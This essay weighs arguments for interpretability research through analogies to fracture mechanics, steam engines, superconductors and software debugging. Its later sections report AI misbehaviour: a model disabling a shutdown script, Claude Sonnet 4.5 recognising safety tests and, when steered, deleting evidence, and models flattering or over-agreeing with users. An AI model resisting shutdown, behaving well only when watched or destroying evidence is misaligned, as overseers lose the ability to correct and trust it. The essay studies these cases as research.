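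Biology therefore supports premise 3 only in part. It gives reason to expect that close study of networks will find real structure, some of it surprising, and that a finding will occasionally meet a need nobody had when it was made. But Brock's enzyme worked everywhere because all cells share the chemistry it relies on, whereas interpretability researchers have to establish how widely each finding applies. A finding tested on only one model is still closer to the observations in Leeuwenhoek's letter than to a general tool like PCR.

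## The comparison with materials and engines

Defenders of interpretability can also look for precedents among things people have built, because neural networks, unlike bacteria, are made for a purpose. Amodei, however, calls people's failure to understand their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Smiths made steel for more than two thousand years before chemists established in the 1780s that it differs from pure iron mainly in its carbon content. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, but physicists had no correct theory of how heat becomes work until about 1850. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still argue over how they work.

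A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Newcomen could have explained what the piston, the boiler and each valve were for, though he didn't understand the underlying physics. Nobody can explain the parts of a language model in the same way. Amodei's footnote on things people understand in principle but not in detail lists economies, snowflakes, cellular automata, human evolution and brain development, none of which is a machine that a company sells. The best precedents may be crops and livestock, which farmers bred for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

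The more unusual AI is, the less the history of other technologies can show about what understanding it would bring. This is a problem for defenders of the general-science argument, because steel and steam are useful precedents only to the extent that Amodei exaggerates how unusual AI is.

### Alchemy and the order of discovery

Researchers argued over this history in December 2017. In a prize speech at NIPS, one of the main AI conferences, Ali Rahimi of Google said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field had many tricks that worked but few explanations of why. One such trick was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Rahimi had planned to add that it works amazingly well, but he panicked on stage and forgot, as his co-winner Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017).

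Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and, worse, wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about. He likened criticising the field for its lack of theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the French engineer whose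 work began thermodynamics.

Whether the inventions on LeCun's list came before theory depends on which theory he picks for each. Radio came before information theory, as he says, but after Maxwell's equations and Hertz's experiments. Newcomen's engine came before thermodynamics, but it worked by condensing steam so that the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and natural philosophers had been studying atmospheric pressure since the 1640s. Thomas Krendl Gilbert made a more general version of this objection to VentureBeat, saying that such earlier engineering rested on natural science, whereas deep learning grew more from a metaphor about neurons than from any clear idea of what intelligence is.

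The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. Recht wrote that he and Rahimi had not meant it as an insult, and Quanta Magazine (2021) notes that alchemy is now considered a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry. Recht and Rahimi wanted controlled experiments like those physicists use to explain complex systems, not less invention or more theorems. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described the problem as one of teaching, because without simple experiments and simple theorems the work looks like magic to newcomers. Much interpretability research would meet their request for controlled experiments.

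Some people go further and conclude from histories like LeCun's that engineers should follow results and leave understanding for later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that even someone who believes this should hope that somebody else is betting on understanding. That argument justifies at least a small field but doesn't settle how large it should be.

LeCun's examples are all about getting a device to work, but Rahimi was worried about what happens when an unexplained device fails. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news report on a later talk, he thought AI had become too important in society for such slapdash methods. The history of cracks in metal is a better test of his worry about failure than the history of the telescope.

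### Why a crack grows

In 1913 the engineer Charles Inglis calculated the stress at the end of an elliptical hole in a stretched plate. For a hole of half-length $a$ whose end has a radius of curvature $\rho$, a pull of $\sigma$ on the plate produces a stress at the end of

$$\sigma_{\text{tip}} = \sigma\left(1 + 2\sqrt{a/\rho}\right).$$

A round hole, where $a = \rho$, triples the stress. A sharp crack has a radius close to zero, so the formula gives an enormous stress even under a light load. Scratched objects survive light loads, so a material can't simply break wherever the stress exceeds its strength.

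Alan Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, found a way round this in 1920 by considering energy instead of the stress at the crack's tip. A stretched plate stores elastic energy, as a rubber band does. When a crack grows, the material on either side of it relaxes and releases some of that energy. But the crack also creates new surface, which takes energy because bonds have to break.

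For a crack of length $2a$ through a plate of unit thickness, the released energy is $\pi\sigma^2a^2/E$, where $E$ is the stiffness of the material. The new surface costs $4a\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the energy per unit area and the factor of 4 covers two faces, each $2a$ long. The net energy is therefore

$$U(a) = 4a\gamma - \frac{\pi\sigma^2a^2}{E}.$$

The cost grows in proportion to the length of the crack and the release grows with its square. A short crack can't pay for its own growth, so it stays as it is. Beyond a certain length, each extra bit of crack releases more energy than it costs, and the crack runs by itself. The change happens where the slope of $U$ is zero, which gives the critical stress:

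$$\sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{2E\gamma}{\pi a}}.$$

Take glass, with a stiffness of 70 billion pascals and a surface energy of about 1 joule per square metre. A crack 2 millimetres long ($a$ = 1 millimetre) will run at

$$\sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 70\times10^{9} \times 1}{\pi \times 0.001}} \approx 6.7 \text{ million pascals},$$

roughly the weight of a 68-kilogram person hanging from each square centimetre. If the crack is a thousand times shorter, the critical stress is about 32 times higher, or 211 million pascals.

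Griffith checked the idea by cutting cracks of different lengths into glass tubes and bulbs and bursting them. The breaking stress multiplied by the square root of the crack length was nearly constant, as the formula requires. He also drew glass into very thin fibres, which have no room for long flaws, and the thinnest were about twenty times as strong as thick rods of the same glass.

### Ships and airliners

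For more than twenty years Griffith's formula made little difference to people who built with metal. Steel near the tip of a crack stretches before it tears, and the stretching absorbs far more energy than making new surface does, so the formula greatly underestimates the strength of cracked steel.

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with welded hulls. Hundreds of welded ships developed serious fractures, and a few of the Liberties broke in half. In January 1943 a new tanker, the *Schenectady*, cracked almost in two while docked in Oregon in calm weather.

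Investigators found that the steel turned brittle in the cold. Many cracks had started at the square corners of hatches, where stress concentrates, or at faulty welds. In a riveted hull a crack often stopped at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it could continue into the next. The remedies did not require Griffith's formula. Shipyards rounded the hatch corners and added riveted straps to stop cracks. Researchers also cut pieces from the broken ships, notched them, and struck them with a heavy pendulum to measure how much energy they absorbed. Plates where a fracture had started usually absorbed very little at the temperature of the accident, and a minimum of 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules) became a common rule for ship steel.

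In the late 1940s George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the physicist Egon Orowan adapted the formula to metals. They replaced the surface energy with the total energy that a growing crack uses up, including the stretching. With $G_c$ for that energy per unit area of crack,

$$\sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{E\,G_c}{\pi a}}.$$

Suppose a steel plate with a stiffness of 200 billion pascals carries a stress of 100 million pascals. If the steel is cold and brittle, with a toughness $G_c$ of 10,000 joules per square metre, a crack will run once it is about 13 centimetres long. If the steel is ten times tougher, the crack must reach about 1.3 metres before it runs. A half-metre crack would therefore be fatal to the brittle ship, but in the tougher one it would not yet run, and the crew might well find and repair it.

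The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Investigators at Farnborough sank a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had actually made, the cabin tore open from a crack at the corner of a window. The manufacturer, de Havilland, had earlier tested a section through about 18,000 cycles. But it had first subjected that section to much higher pressures, which stretched the metal around the openings and made them last longer than those of an ordinary Comet.

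Around 1961 the engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found a way to predict how fast such cracks grow. Let $K = \sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$, which combines the stress with the length of the crack, and let $\Delta K$ be the amount by which it changes during one cycle of loading. Then the growth per cycle is

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\,(\Delta K)^m,$$

where engineers measure $C$ and $m$ for each metal. For many metals $m$ is about 3, so doubling the change in stress makes a crack grow about eight times as fast. Several leading journals rejected the paper.

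In 1969 an American F-111 warplane lost a wing after only about 100 flight hours because inspectors had missed a flaw in a steel fitting. The US Air Force then required designers to assume that every new aircraft already has cracks, and the American civil regulator adopted a similar rule in 1978. Engineers now take the largest crack that an inspection could miss and calculate how many flights it would take to grow long enough to break the part. If it would take 20,000 flights, mechanics inspect the part at least every 10,000, so that they have two chances to find the crack.

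### How much of this anyone foresaw

Griffith had practical aims. He had been working for an aircraft laboratory on how scratches affect strength, and he claimed at the start of his paper that the work bore directly on engineering as well as on the forces that hold solids together. This rough prediction of its impact was correct, but he could not have foreseen welded cargo ships or pressurised jets, and the inspection timetable came more than fifty years after his paper.

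Engineers also learned much from accidents and testing. The pendulum rule came from pieces of broken ships, the evidence against the Comet from a test in a water tank, and the Air Force's rule from an aircraft that lost a wing. But a test shows only whether one piece survived, and the theory let engineers calculate the safe length of a crack in a piece that nobody had tested. Without it, they could have built stronger aircraft, but they would have had little basis for choosing 10,000 flights over 1,000 or 50,000.

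Fracture mechanics therefore supports the moderate form of the general-science argument fairly well, though it may not be typical, since people remember it because it succeeded. Its safety benefits also depended on disasters that showed engineers which problem to solve, and AI safety researchers hope to make progress without such disasters.

### Engines before thermodynamics

The science of steam engines grew out of work on the engines themselves. In 1763 and 1764, James Watt was repairing a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow. He measured its steam consumption and found that each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume of steam, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to heat it again. He solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He worked this out through careful measurement, about sixty years before Carnot published his theory of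 heat engines in 1824.

Carnot complained that engineers were still improving engines almost by chance. He asked whether there was a limit to the work that a given amount of heat could do, whatever the design. In its later form, his answer is that no engine can turn more than a fraction

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin) can't exceed 16 per cent. At 200°C the limit is 34 per cent. Watt's engines managed only about 3 per cent, so engineers could see that there was much left to gain and that hotter steam would help. Rudolf Diesel began from Carnot's reasoning when he designed his engine in the 1890s. Thermodynamics also became a foundation of refrigeration and of much of chemistry, far from anything that mine owners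 had wanted from it.

Thermodynamics is the best historical case for Ngo, because it began with the steam engine and proved useful nearly everywhere. It gives less support to premise 4, that interpretability is the way to reach such a science. Carnot found his limit on engine efficiency by ignoring the pistons and valves and treating an engine as anything that takes in heat at one temperature and releases heat at a lower one. Studying the parts of every engine in Cornwall would not have led him to it. The commenter who preferred mathematical theories of deep learning could cite Carnot in support.

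Under Charbel-Raphaël's post, another commenter used thermodynamics as a warning. He said he could not tell the continuing search for ways to control a highly capable AI from medieval attempts to build a perpetual motion machine, which in his account ended only when sound theory proved it impossible. But repeated failure had convinced people that such machines were impossible before they could explain why. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for them in 1775, and Carnot later assumed their impossibility to derive his limit. The commenter says he has an argument that shows a similar limit for AI, but no result about AI has won general agreement as Carnot's did.

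Thermodynamics did little to make engines safe. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people throughout the nineteenth century. Inspectors, insurers and written standards brought the deaths down. The code that American mechanical engineers adopted in 1914 required boilers to be strong enough to hold five times their working pressure.

### Superconductors and the facts that matter

Materials came up directly in the interpretability dispute in August 2023, when LK-99, which Korean researchers claimed was a room-temperature superconductor, was in the news. One of Charbel-Raphaël's commenters recalled someone saying that the way to produce more superconductors, which carry current without resistance, was to understand them, because people could then design one that is easier to mass-produce. The remark reminded the commenter of what Ngo had said about safety by design.

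He had three objections. The effort to understand may fail. Designing a useful new material is a separate problem, on which people can fail for decades even with a good theory. And there are other ways to make progress, some based on observed regularities and others on a different kind of model. Interpretability researchers use "understanding how networks work" to mean being able to give certain kinds of mechanistic explanation for certain standard examples. Such explanations don't form a general body of knowledge that people can later apply to whatever they need.

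The history of superconductors mostly supports him. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 but had no accepted microscopic theory of it until 1957. Researchers found the niobium alloys used in hospital scanner magnets largely by trial and error. Companies make tape from a family of ceramic superconductors discovered in 1986, although physicists still don't agree on why they work. Theorists did correctly predict in 2014 that hydrogen sulphide would superconduct at unusually high temperatures, but only under more than a million atmospheres of pressure, which is too high for industrial use.

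Yet the 1957 theory had a use that wire makers would not have asked for. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a student at Cambridge, used it to predict that a current could flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier. Devices based on this effect can detect the magnetic field of a working brain. Ngo could fairly cite this as an unpredictable payoff, though it benefited neurologists rather than wire makers.

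The commenter's deeper objection, that only some facts about a network's insides matter for its safety, also applies to fracture. Nearly all the facts about the atoms in a steel plate are irrelevant to whether it will break. Griffith and Irwin showed that fracture depends on the stress, the length of the worst crack, and the toughness of the metal. Before their work, someone could have studied the plate under a perfect microscope for years without knowing that crack length mattered. Interpretability researchers can examine networks in great detail but have no agreed list of what makes one dangerous. Such a list would be more useful than another million features, though they may need to look at many features to find it.

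### Where metal and models differ

The comparison fails in several ways that matter for safety, one of which is that materials obey fixed laws. Batches of steel vary a great deal, as wartime shipyards discovered, but the relation between toughness, stress and crack length is the same for every batch. Engineers can therefore measure a new steel and use the measurements in an existing equation. AI researchers have scaling laws, which predict a network's average error from its size and the amount of training, but they have no equation that predicts whether a model will deceive someone.

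Engineers also know when a small sample can stand in for a large structure. A thin piece of metal can seem tougher than a thick one, so a standard rule sets the minimum thickness of a test piece at

$$B = 2.5\left(\frac{K_c}{\sigma_y}\right)^2,$$

where $K_c = \sqrt{E\,G_c}$ is the toughness and $\sigma_y$ is the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently. For a steel with a toughness of 45 and a yield stress of 450 (in millions of pascals, with lengths in metres), the piece must be at least 2.5 centimetres thick. Nobody can calculate how large a toy network must be before its circuits show what happens in a commercial model.

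Metal also can't detect a test, whereas a language model that detects one may behave differently because of it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. De Havilland's test section misled its makers for a physical reason, and engineers who knew about the earlier pressure tests could explain the result and avoid repeating it. Cryptography may be a closer comparison, because a cipher has to resist people who are trying to defeat it, and a long run of apparent success is weak evidence that it can. In Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the quarrel between Rahimi and LeCun, the author says he often tells students that cryptography before its modern theory resembled alchemy. German officers trusted the Enigma machine partly because it had an enormous number of possible settings, but Polish and British codebreakers read its messages.

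Another of Charbel-Raphaël's commenters used steel to argue the opposite. He was defending reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he thought that things had often worked well long before anyone could explain them. He was replying to the objection that nobody knows whether the method works. The steel example doesn't answer that objection, because a smith could test a blade by bending it. No comparable test shows how a model will behave when it is much more capable than the people who rate it.

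Finally, engineers can allow for what they don't know by building in a safety margin. They could write the boiler code without understanding exactly how steel tears, because requiring boilers to hold five times their working pressure covered much of what they didn't know. This only works when people can measure the danger on a scale, and when adding more of something, such as thickness, reliably makes the object safer. Nobody has agreed on such a scale for the behaviour of AI systems. A developer can report that a model misbehaved in one test out of ten thousand, but there is no accepted way to say what load it would carry in use, or what it would mean to build it five times stronger. The lack of a margin makes understanding more valuable for AI than it was for boilers, but no easier to get.

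## The comparison with debugging software

Engineers can give a boiler a safety margin by making its walls thicker, but programmers have no equivalent for software, and one wrong character can break a program. Programmers therefore depend on finding the cause of each fault, and they have good tools for this. Leo Gao uses these tools as an analogy for what he hopes interpretability will give AI developers.

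### A faulty till

Suppose a shop's till runs this short Python function, which should add up what a customer has bought.

```python
def total(prices, basket=[]):
    basket.extend(prices)
    return sum(basket)
```

The first customer buys items for £4 and £6, and the till shows £10. The next customer buys one item for £5, and the till shows £15.

The programmer can look for the fault with print statements, lines of code that display values as the program runs. She prints the prices going in and sees 5, which is right. She prints the result and sees 15, which she already knew. Because 15 is three times 5, she may suspect that the till counts each item three times and spend an afternoon looking for a repetition that doesn't exist.

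A debugger pauses a program at a chosen line and shows every variable. A programmer uses one to pause a till program before it adds anything for the second customer, and sees that `basket` already contains 4 and 6 from the first. Python creates the empty list only once and reuses it for every customer. She hadn't printed `basket` because she didn't realize she was assuming it started empty.

Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that gaining mechanistic understanding would be like moving from print statements to a debugger. Each experiment with print statements gives only a few bits of information, which can add up to a misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a debugger suddenly notices many wrong assumptions. Gao expects the gain to be largest for questions that a model's outward behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming.

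He also compares how people fix software and models. The programmer could restart the till before every customer, and the totals would be right, but she wouldn't know why, and nothing would warn her when someone forgot to restart it. Gao likens this to toggling vaguely relevant settings until broken software works again. Developers who train a bad habit out of a model without knowing its cause are in the same position.

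The step from print statements to a debugger is smaller than Gao suggests. Many experienced programmers rarely use debuggers, and Brian Kernighan, who co-wrote the standard textbook on C, said in 1979 that careful thought and well-placed print statements were still the most effective debugging tool.

Companies that sell interpretability make the same comparison. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* asks for equivalents of stack traces, which list the chain of calls that led to an error, and of tools for viewing a program's variables as it runs. It points out that developers get no error message when a model misbehaves, so they retrain it on different data. Its main example is the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which flattered users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, and Goodfire thinks better tools might have let them trace that feeling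 to a cause. That may be true, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in saying so, and testing the model's behavior had already produced a warning, which OpenAI didn't act on.

### What a debugger needs

The debugger worked on the till's software because someone had written the source code. A network's weights record exactly what it computes, much as machine code does for an ordinary program, but they were not translated from human-readable source code. Security specialists can work out what a virus does without its source code, but the work is slow. It succeeds partly because a person wrote the virus and a standard tool translated it into machine code, which leaves recognisable patterns.

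When programmers debug software, the names of variables and functions help them decide where to start, though names can mislead. A neural network's units have only numbers. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most seem to serve many functions. People can name the components that a sparse autoencoder produces, but each name is a guess they have to test.

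She also knew that the total should have been £5 and that the basket should have started empty. Developers can often judge a model's answer, though they may disagree about where kindness becomes flattery. But they don't know what the values inside the network should have been, so when they pause it, they see thousands of numbers and can't tell which are wrong. Researchers partly get round this by comparing a good answer with a bad one, or a model before and after extra training. Goodfire likens this to the tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file.

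Finally, the fault in the till's software was in one line, where she could correct it, whereas a network's faults often have no single location, because one concept is spread over many units and the network may compensate for a change.

### Self-repair

In 2022 researchers studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They explained this behaviour with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. A few of these heads copied the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled them, the model did almost as well as before, because other heads that had contributed little copied the name instead.

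Researchers call this self-repair. Part of it comes from "negative heads", which lower the score of an answer when other heads raise it. When those other heads are off, the negative heads lower the score less.

Suppose the main head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, a negative head subtracts 1, and a backup head adds nothing, so the score is 2. A researcher disables the main head. The negative head then subtracts nothing and the backup head adds 1.5, so the score is 1.5. The researcher concludes that the main head added only half a point, when it had added 3.

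If developers want to remove the behaviour, disabling the part responsible leaves three quarters of it in place. They can also look for the backup, but the number of experiments grows quickly. Disabling the 144 heads one at a time takes 144 experiments, disabling every pair takes 10,296, and disabling every group of three takes 487,344. Engineers also build programs with backups, such as a spare server that starts when the main one fails, but they designed those backups and can look them up.

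### Training networks that are easier to debug

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI have tried changing the networks instead of the tools used to study them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero after every training step. The sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand, so each neuron had few connections and the network could not easily spread a computation across many neurons.

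They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the text.

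A different circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. Anyone who understands this can predict that the model may make errors in long texts. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets in a text of 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In a text of 100 symbols, the average falls to 0.02, and the model mistakenly writes only one.

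Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the model failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability, whose mechanisms they had not studied, failed too. This is the best evidence for the debugger comparison, because the researchers found a fault by studying one model's mechanism and then found the same fault in other models. The fault is minor, though, and a tester who happened to try long lists would also have found it.

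Gao contrasts these circuits with the one from 2022, which used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left out the network's other main type of layer. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, because his team trained new models to be readable, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one.

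He guesses that the method will extend to existing models, and there is some early evidence that it will. His team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

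*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual weights in sparse models, which is not true of dense ones. The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say nobody will be able to interpret the most capable models fully this way. Training a sparse model is like rewriting a tangled program clearly. The rewrite solves the programmer's problem if customers then use the new version, but nobody is going to sell a chatbot that costs hundreds of times as much to run. The sparse models may still teach researchers what to look for in ordinary ones.

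### Tracing bad answers to features

OpenAI researchers have also tried to debug dense models. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) examined two that misbehaved. Extra training had taught one to give inaccurate health information, and it had begun to misbehave in unrelated ways as well. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt, 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second.

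They typically use a sparse autoencoder with two million components, and disabling each in turn would take far too long. So they estimated the effect. Let $a$ be the network's activations on a prompt, $\bar{a}$ their average over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction that component $i$ represents, and $g$ the rate at which the model's error on a given answer rises as the activations change. The amount that the answer owes to component $i$ is then roughly

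$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big).$$

A component's value for an answer is large when the component is unusually active and increasing its activity makes the answer more likely. For every component, the researchers subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one. They then tested the 100 components with the largest differences by steering each one, and GPT-5 graded the results.

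Many of the 100 components could make the misbehaving model better or a well-behaved model worse. To the researchers' surprise, the same component topped the list in both cases. They called it "provocative" because it is associated with words like "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produced violent, extreme rhetoric. It increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and unwarranted agreement by 40 per cent. Someone reading the two models' answers would have had little reason to suspect that over-agreeable answers and generally harmful ones shared a cause.

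So a debugger for dense models can find something, even without source code or a specification for the internal values. But it did not trace the fault to one place, since dozens of components had some influence. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared their method only with an older one that uses the same autoencoder. For the health model, the researchers already knew that bad training data had caused the problem. The study therefore doesn't meet Charbel-Raphaël's demand for a case in which looking inside the model beats ordinary methods.

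### How much can anyone understand?

A programmer would expect to understand a three-line function completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, asked how large a network can be and still be completely understood. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. At the time, the largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

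ARC defines an explanation unusually strictly. Researchers must work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. To judge whether they fully understand the network, they add up the coincidences that the explanation relies on, measured in bits, and compare the total with the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network.

The network for lists of two numbers has 10 weights and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. To explain this, the researchers checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, which is 14 bits. They made four comparisons between coefficients, for another 4 bits. They also relied on two pairs of coefficients being equal to within one part in $2^{11}$, which is 11 bits each. The total is

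$$14 + 4 + 2\times 11 = 40 \text{ bits},$$

plausibly about as much as training had to put in. Nothing surprising is left over, so ARC counts the network as understood.

The method went through the possible inputs region by region, and the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. The method was already unworkable for a network with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could explain what five of the network's 16 neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Using this idea, the researchers built by hand a somewhat larger network that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other neurons in the original network are densely connected, and nobody could derive its 95.3 per cent accuracy from the weights.

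Anyone can measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, though, by running it on 10,000 random lists. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough if someone could estimate the accuracy equally well from the weights with the same amount of computing. By this standard, outside testing still works better than internal analysis on a network millions of times smaller than a commercial language model.

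The argument under Gao's post was about whether full understanding is possible even in principle. The reader who had said a person can't contain all the detail in a model also considered an easier goal, being able to answer any particular question given plenty of time. The reader argued that this doesn't help, because the person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. The reader had once hoped good rough arguments would be enough, but self-repair and negative heads had made this hard in practice. Even so, the reader wanted most of the work Gao described to continue, and mainly disliked the appeal to a goal that is probably impossible.

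Programmers have the same trouble with large programs. Nobody understands every line of an operating system, yet people can repair operating systems daily because most programs are divided into separate parts, so a mistake in the checkout code can't easily change what the inventory code does. How much hidden structure a researcher has to rule out in a network depends on whether it is divided this way too. In the sparse model, the four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person can check the other 32 in an afternoon. The channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the pieces that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

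Another reader defended ambitious work without claiming that full understanding is attainable. This reader worried that training against a warning signal rewards models for hiding it. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the underlying problem, and might be harder for models to evade. This seems to me the better defence, because it requires only more understanding than people have now. But that understanding has to be about causes, and the evidence for causal understanding still comes mostly from small or specially trained networks.

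### When to look inside

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a case in which a debugger was unnecessary. A model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer. Its instructions said that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem, before it had finished them all. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. To an anxious reader, this looks like an AI protecting itself.

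Examining the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading the reasoning it wrote out before acting. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. This was print-statement debugging, and it showed that the fault was in the instructions.

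The method depended on the model's written reasoning fairly reflecting what it was doing. OpenAI found such reasoning useful in its own work on misaligned models, but warned that this may not last and that some models don't write out their reasoning. A model that wanted to avoid shutdown and expected people to read its reasoning could also have pretended to be confused, but this model obeyed after it was given the new prompt, which is evidence against that.

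Looking inside a model is most likely to be worth the effort when outside testing can't distinguish between the explanations that matter. That happens if an honest model and a deceptive one would give the same answers, if the model recognises the test, or if the failure is very rare. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, testers who try 10,000 cases have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC's analysis of the 10-weight network found an error rate of one in 13,000 with a handful of calculations, where random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples. Nobody can yet do this for a large model, but it would be better than outside testing there if it worked.

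In other cases, developers should try outside methods first because they take less work. A developer who can reproduce the fault, read the model's reasoning and change the prompt will usually learn enough that way. She should be more cautious about relying on these methods if the same fault would be catastrophic in a later model, since a prompt that fixes one model may not fix the next.

Gao's comparison is therefore a different kind of argument from Ngo's, because Gao predicts a specific benefit, that developers will find the causes of misbehaviour and make repairs that last. Someone could test this by giving two groups the same misbehaving model, letting only one look inside, and seeing who finds the cause and whose repair survives further training. If the group with access to the internals repeatedly did worse, that would seriously weaken Gao's comparison but not Ngo's argument, since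 Ngo doesn't claim that understanding networks will help with debugging.

Goodfire compares interpretability to debugging software, but also predicts that the science will be useful in unexpected ways. It likens interpretability to the microscope, which mattered more for the biology it made possible than as a diagnostic tool. A company that failed to deliver a debugging tool could still use this second argument to justify its work, so customers and funders should ask whether they are paying for a debugging tool or for open-ended research.

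A debugging success can still give Ngo some support, as the "provocative" component does. Dupre la Tour and Mossing were looking for the causes of two particular faults and did not expect to find one component behind both. But like Pasteur, they were working on a definite problem, so their discovery gives no reason to think that researchers do better without a definite problem.

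## What interpretability research has led to so far

The "provocative" component was a useful surprise, but one surprise is not enough to establish premise 4, which says that interpretability yields the kind of understanding that pays off in unforeseen ways. As of October 2026, the field has enough results for a rough test of the premise. A result supports it most strongly if people have used the result, nobody had planned that use, and no simpler method would have done as well.

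### A safety test that stopped working

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios where an AI system could do something wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. But in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. This result could mean that the model had improved, or that it behaved well when it suspected a test.

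Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers tried to find out which. They derived a direction for "this is a test" from pairs of short statements, one saying that the assistant was being tested and the other that it was talking to a user, and steered the model away from it. They also steered the model away from sparse autoencoder components that seemed to represent tests or fakery.

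Steering Sonnet 4.5 along each direction made it mention testing less often, and some directions made it misbehave. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been passing company secrets to students and learns that a compliance scan is coming. Without steering, it normally refused to destroy the evidence, but with steering it deleted the files. When the researchers steered the model equally strongly along ten random autoencoder components, it never misbehaved.

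In Anthropic's experiment, the most effective steering directions raised the misalignment rate from 0 to 8 or 9 per cent, but most gave between 1 and 5 per cent or no misalignment at all. In a test about financial crime, the model never misbehaved, with or without steering. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the directions contained something about ethics as well as testing, or that steering had made the model reason less carefully. The experiment is good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but the often-repeated rise from 0 to 8 per cent doesn't give the true misalignment rate.

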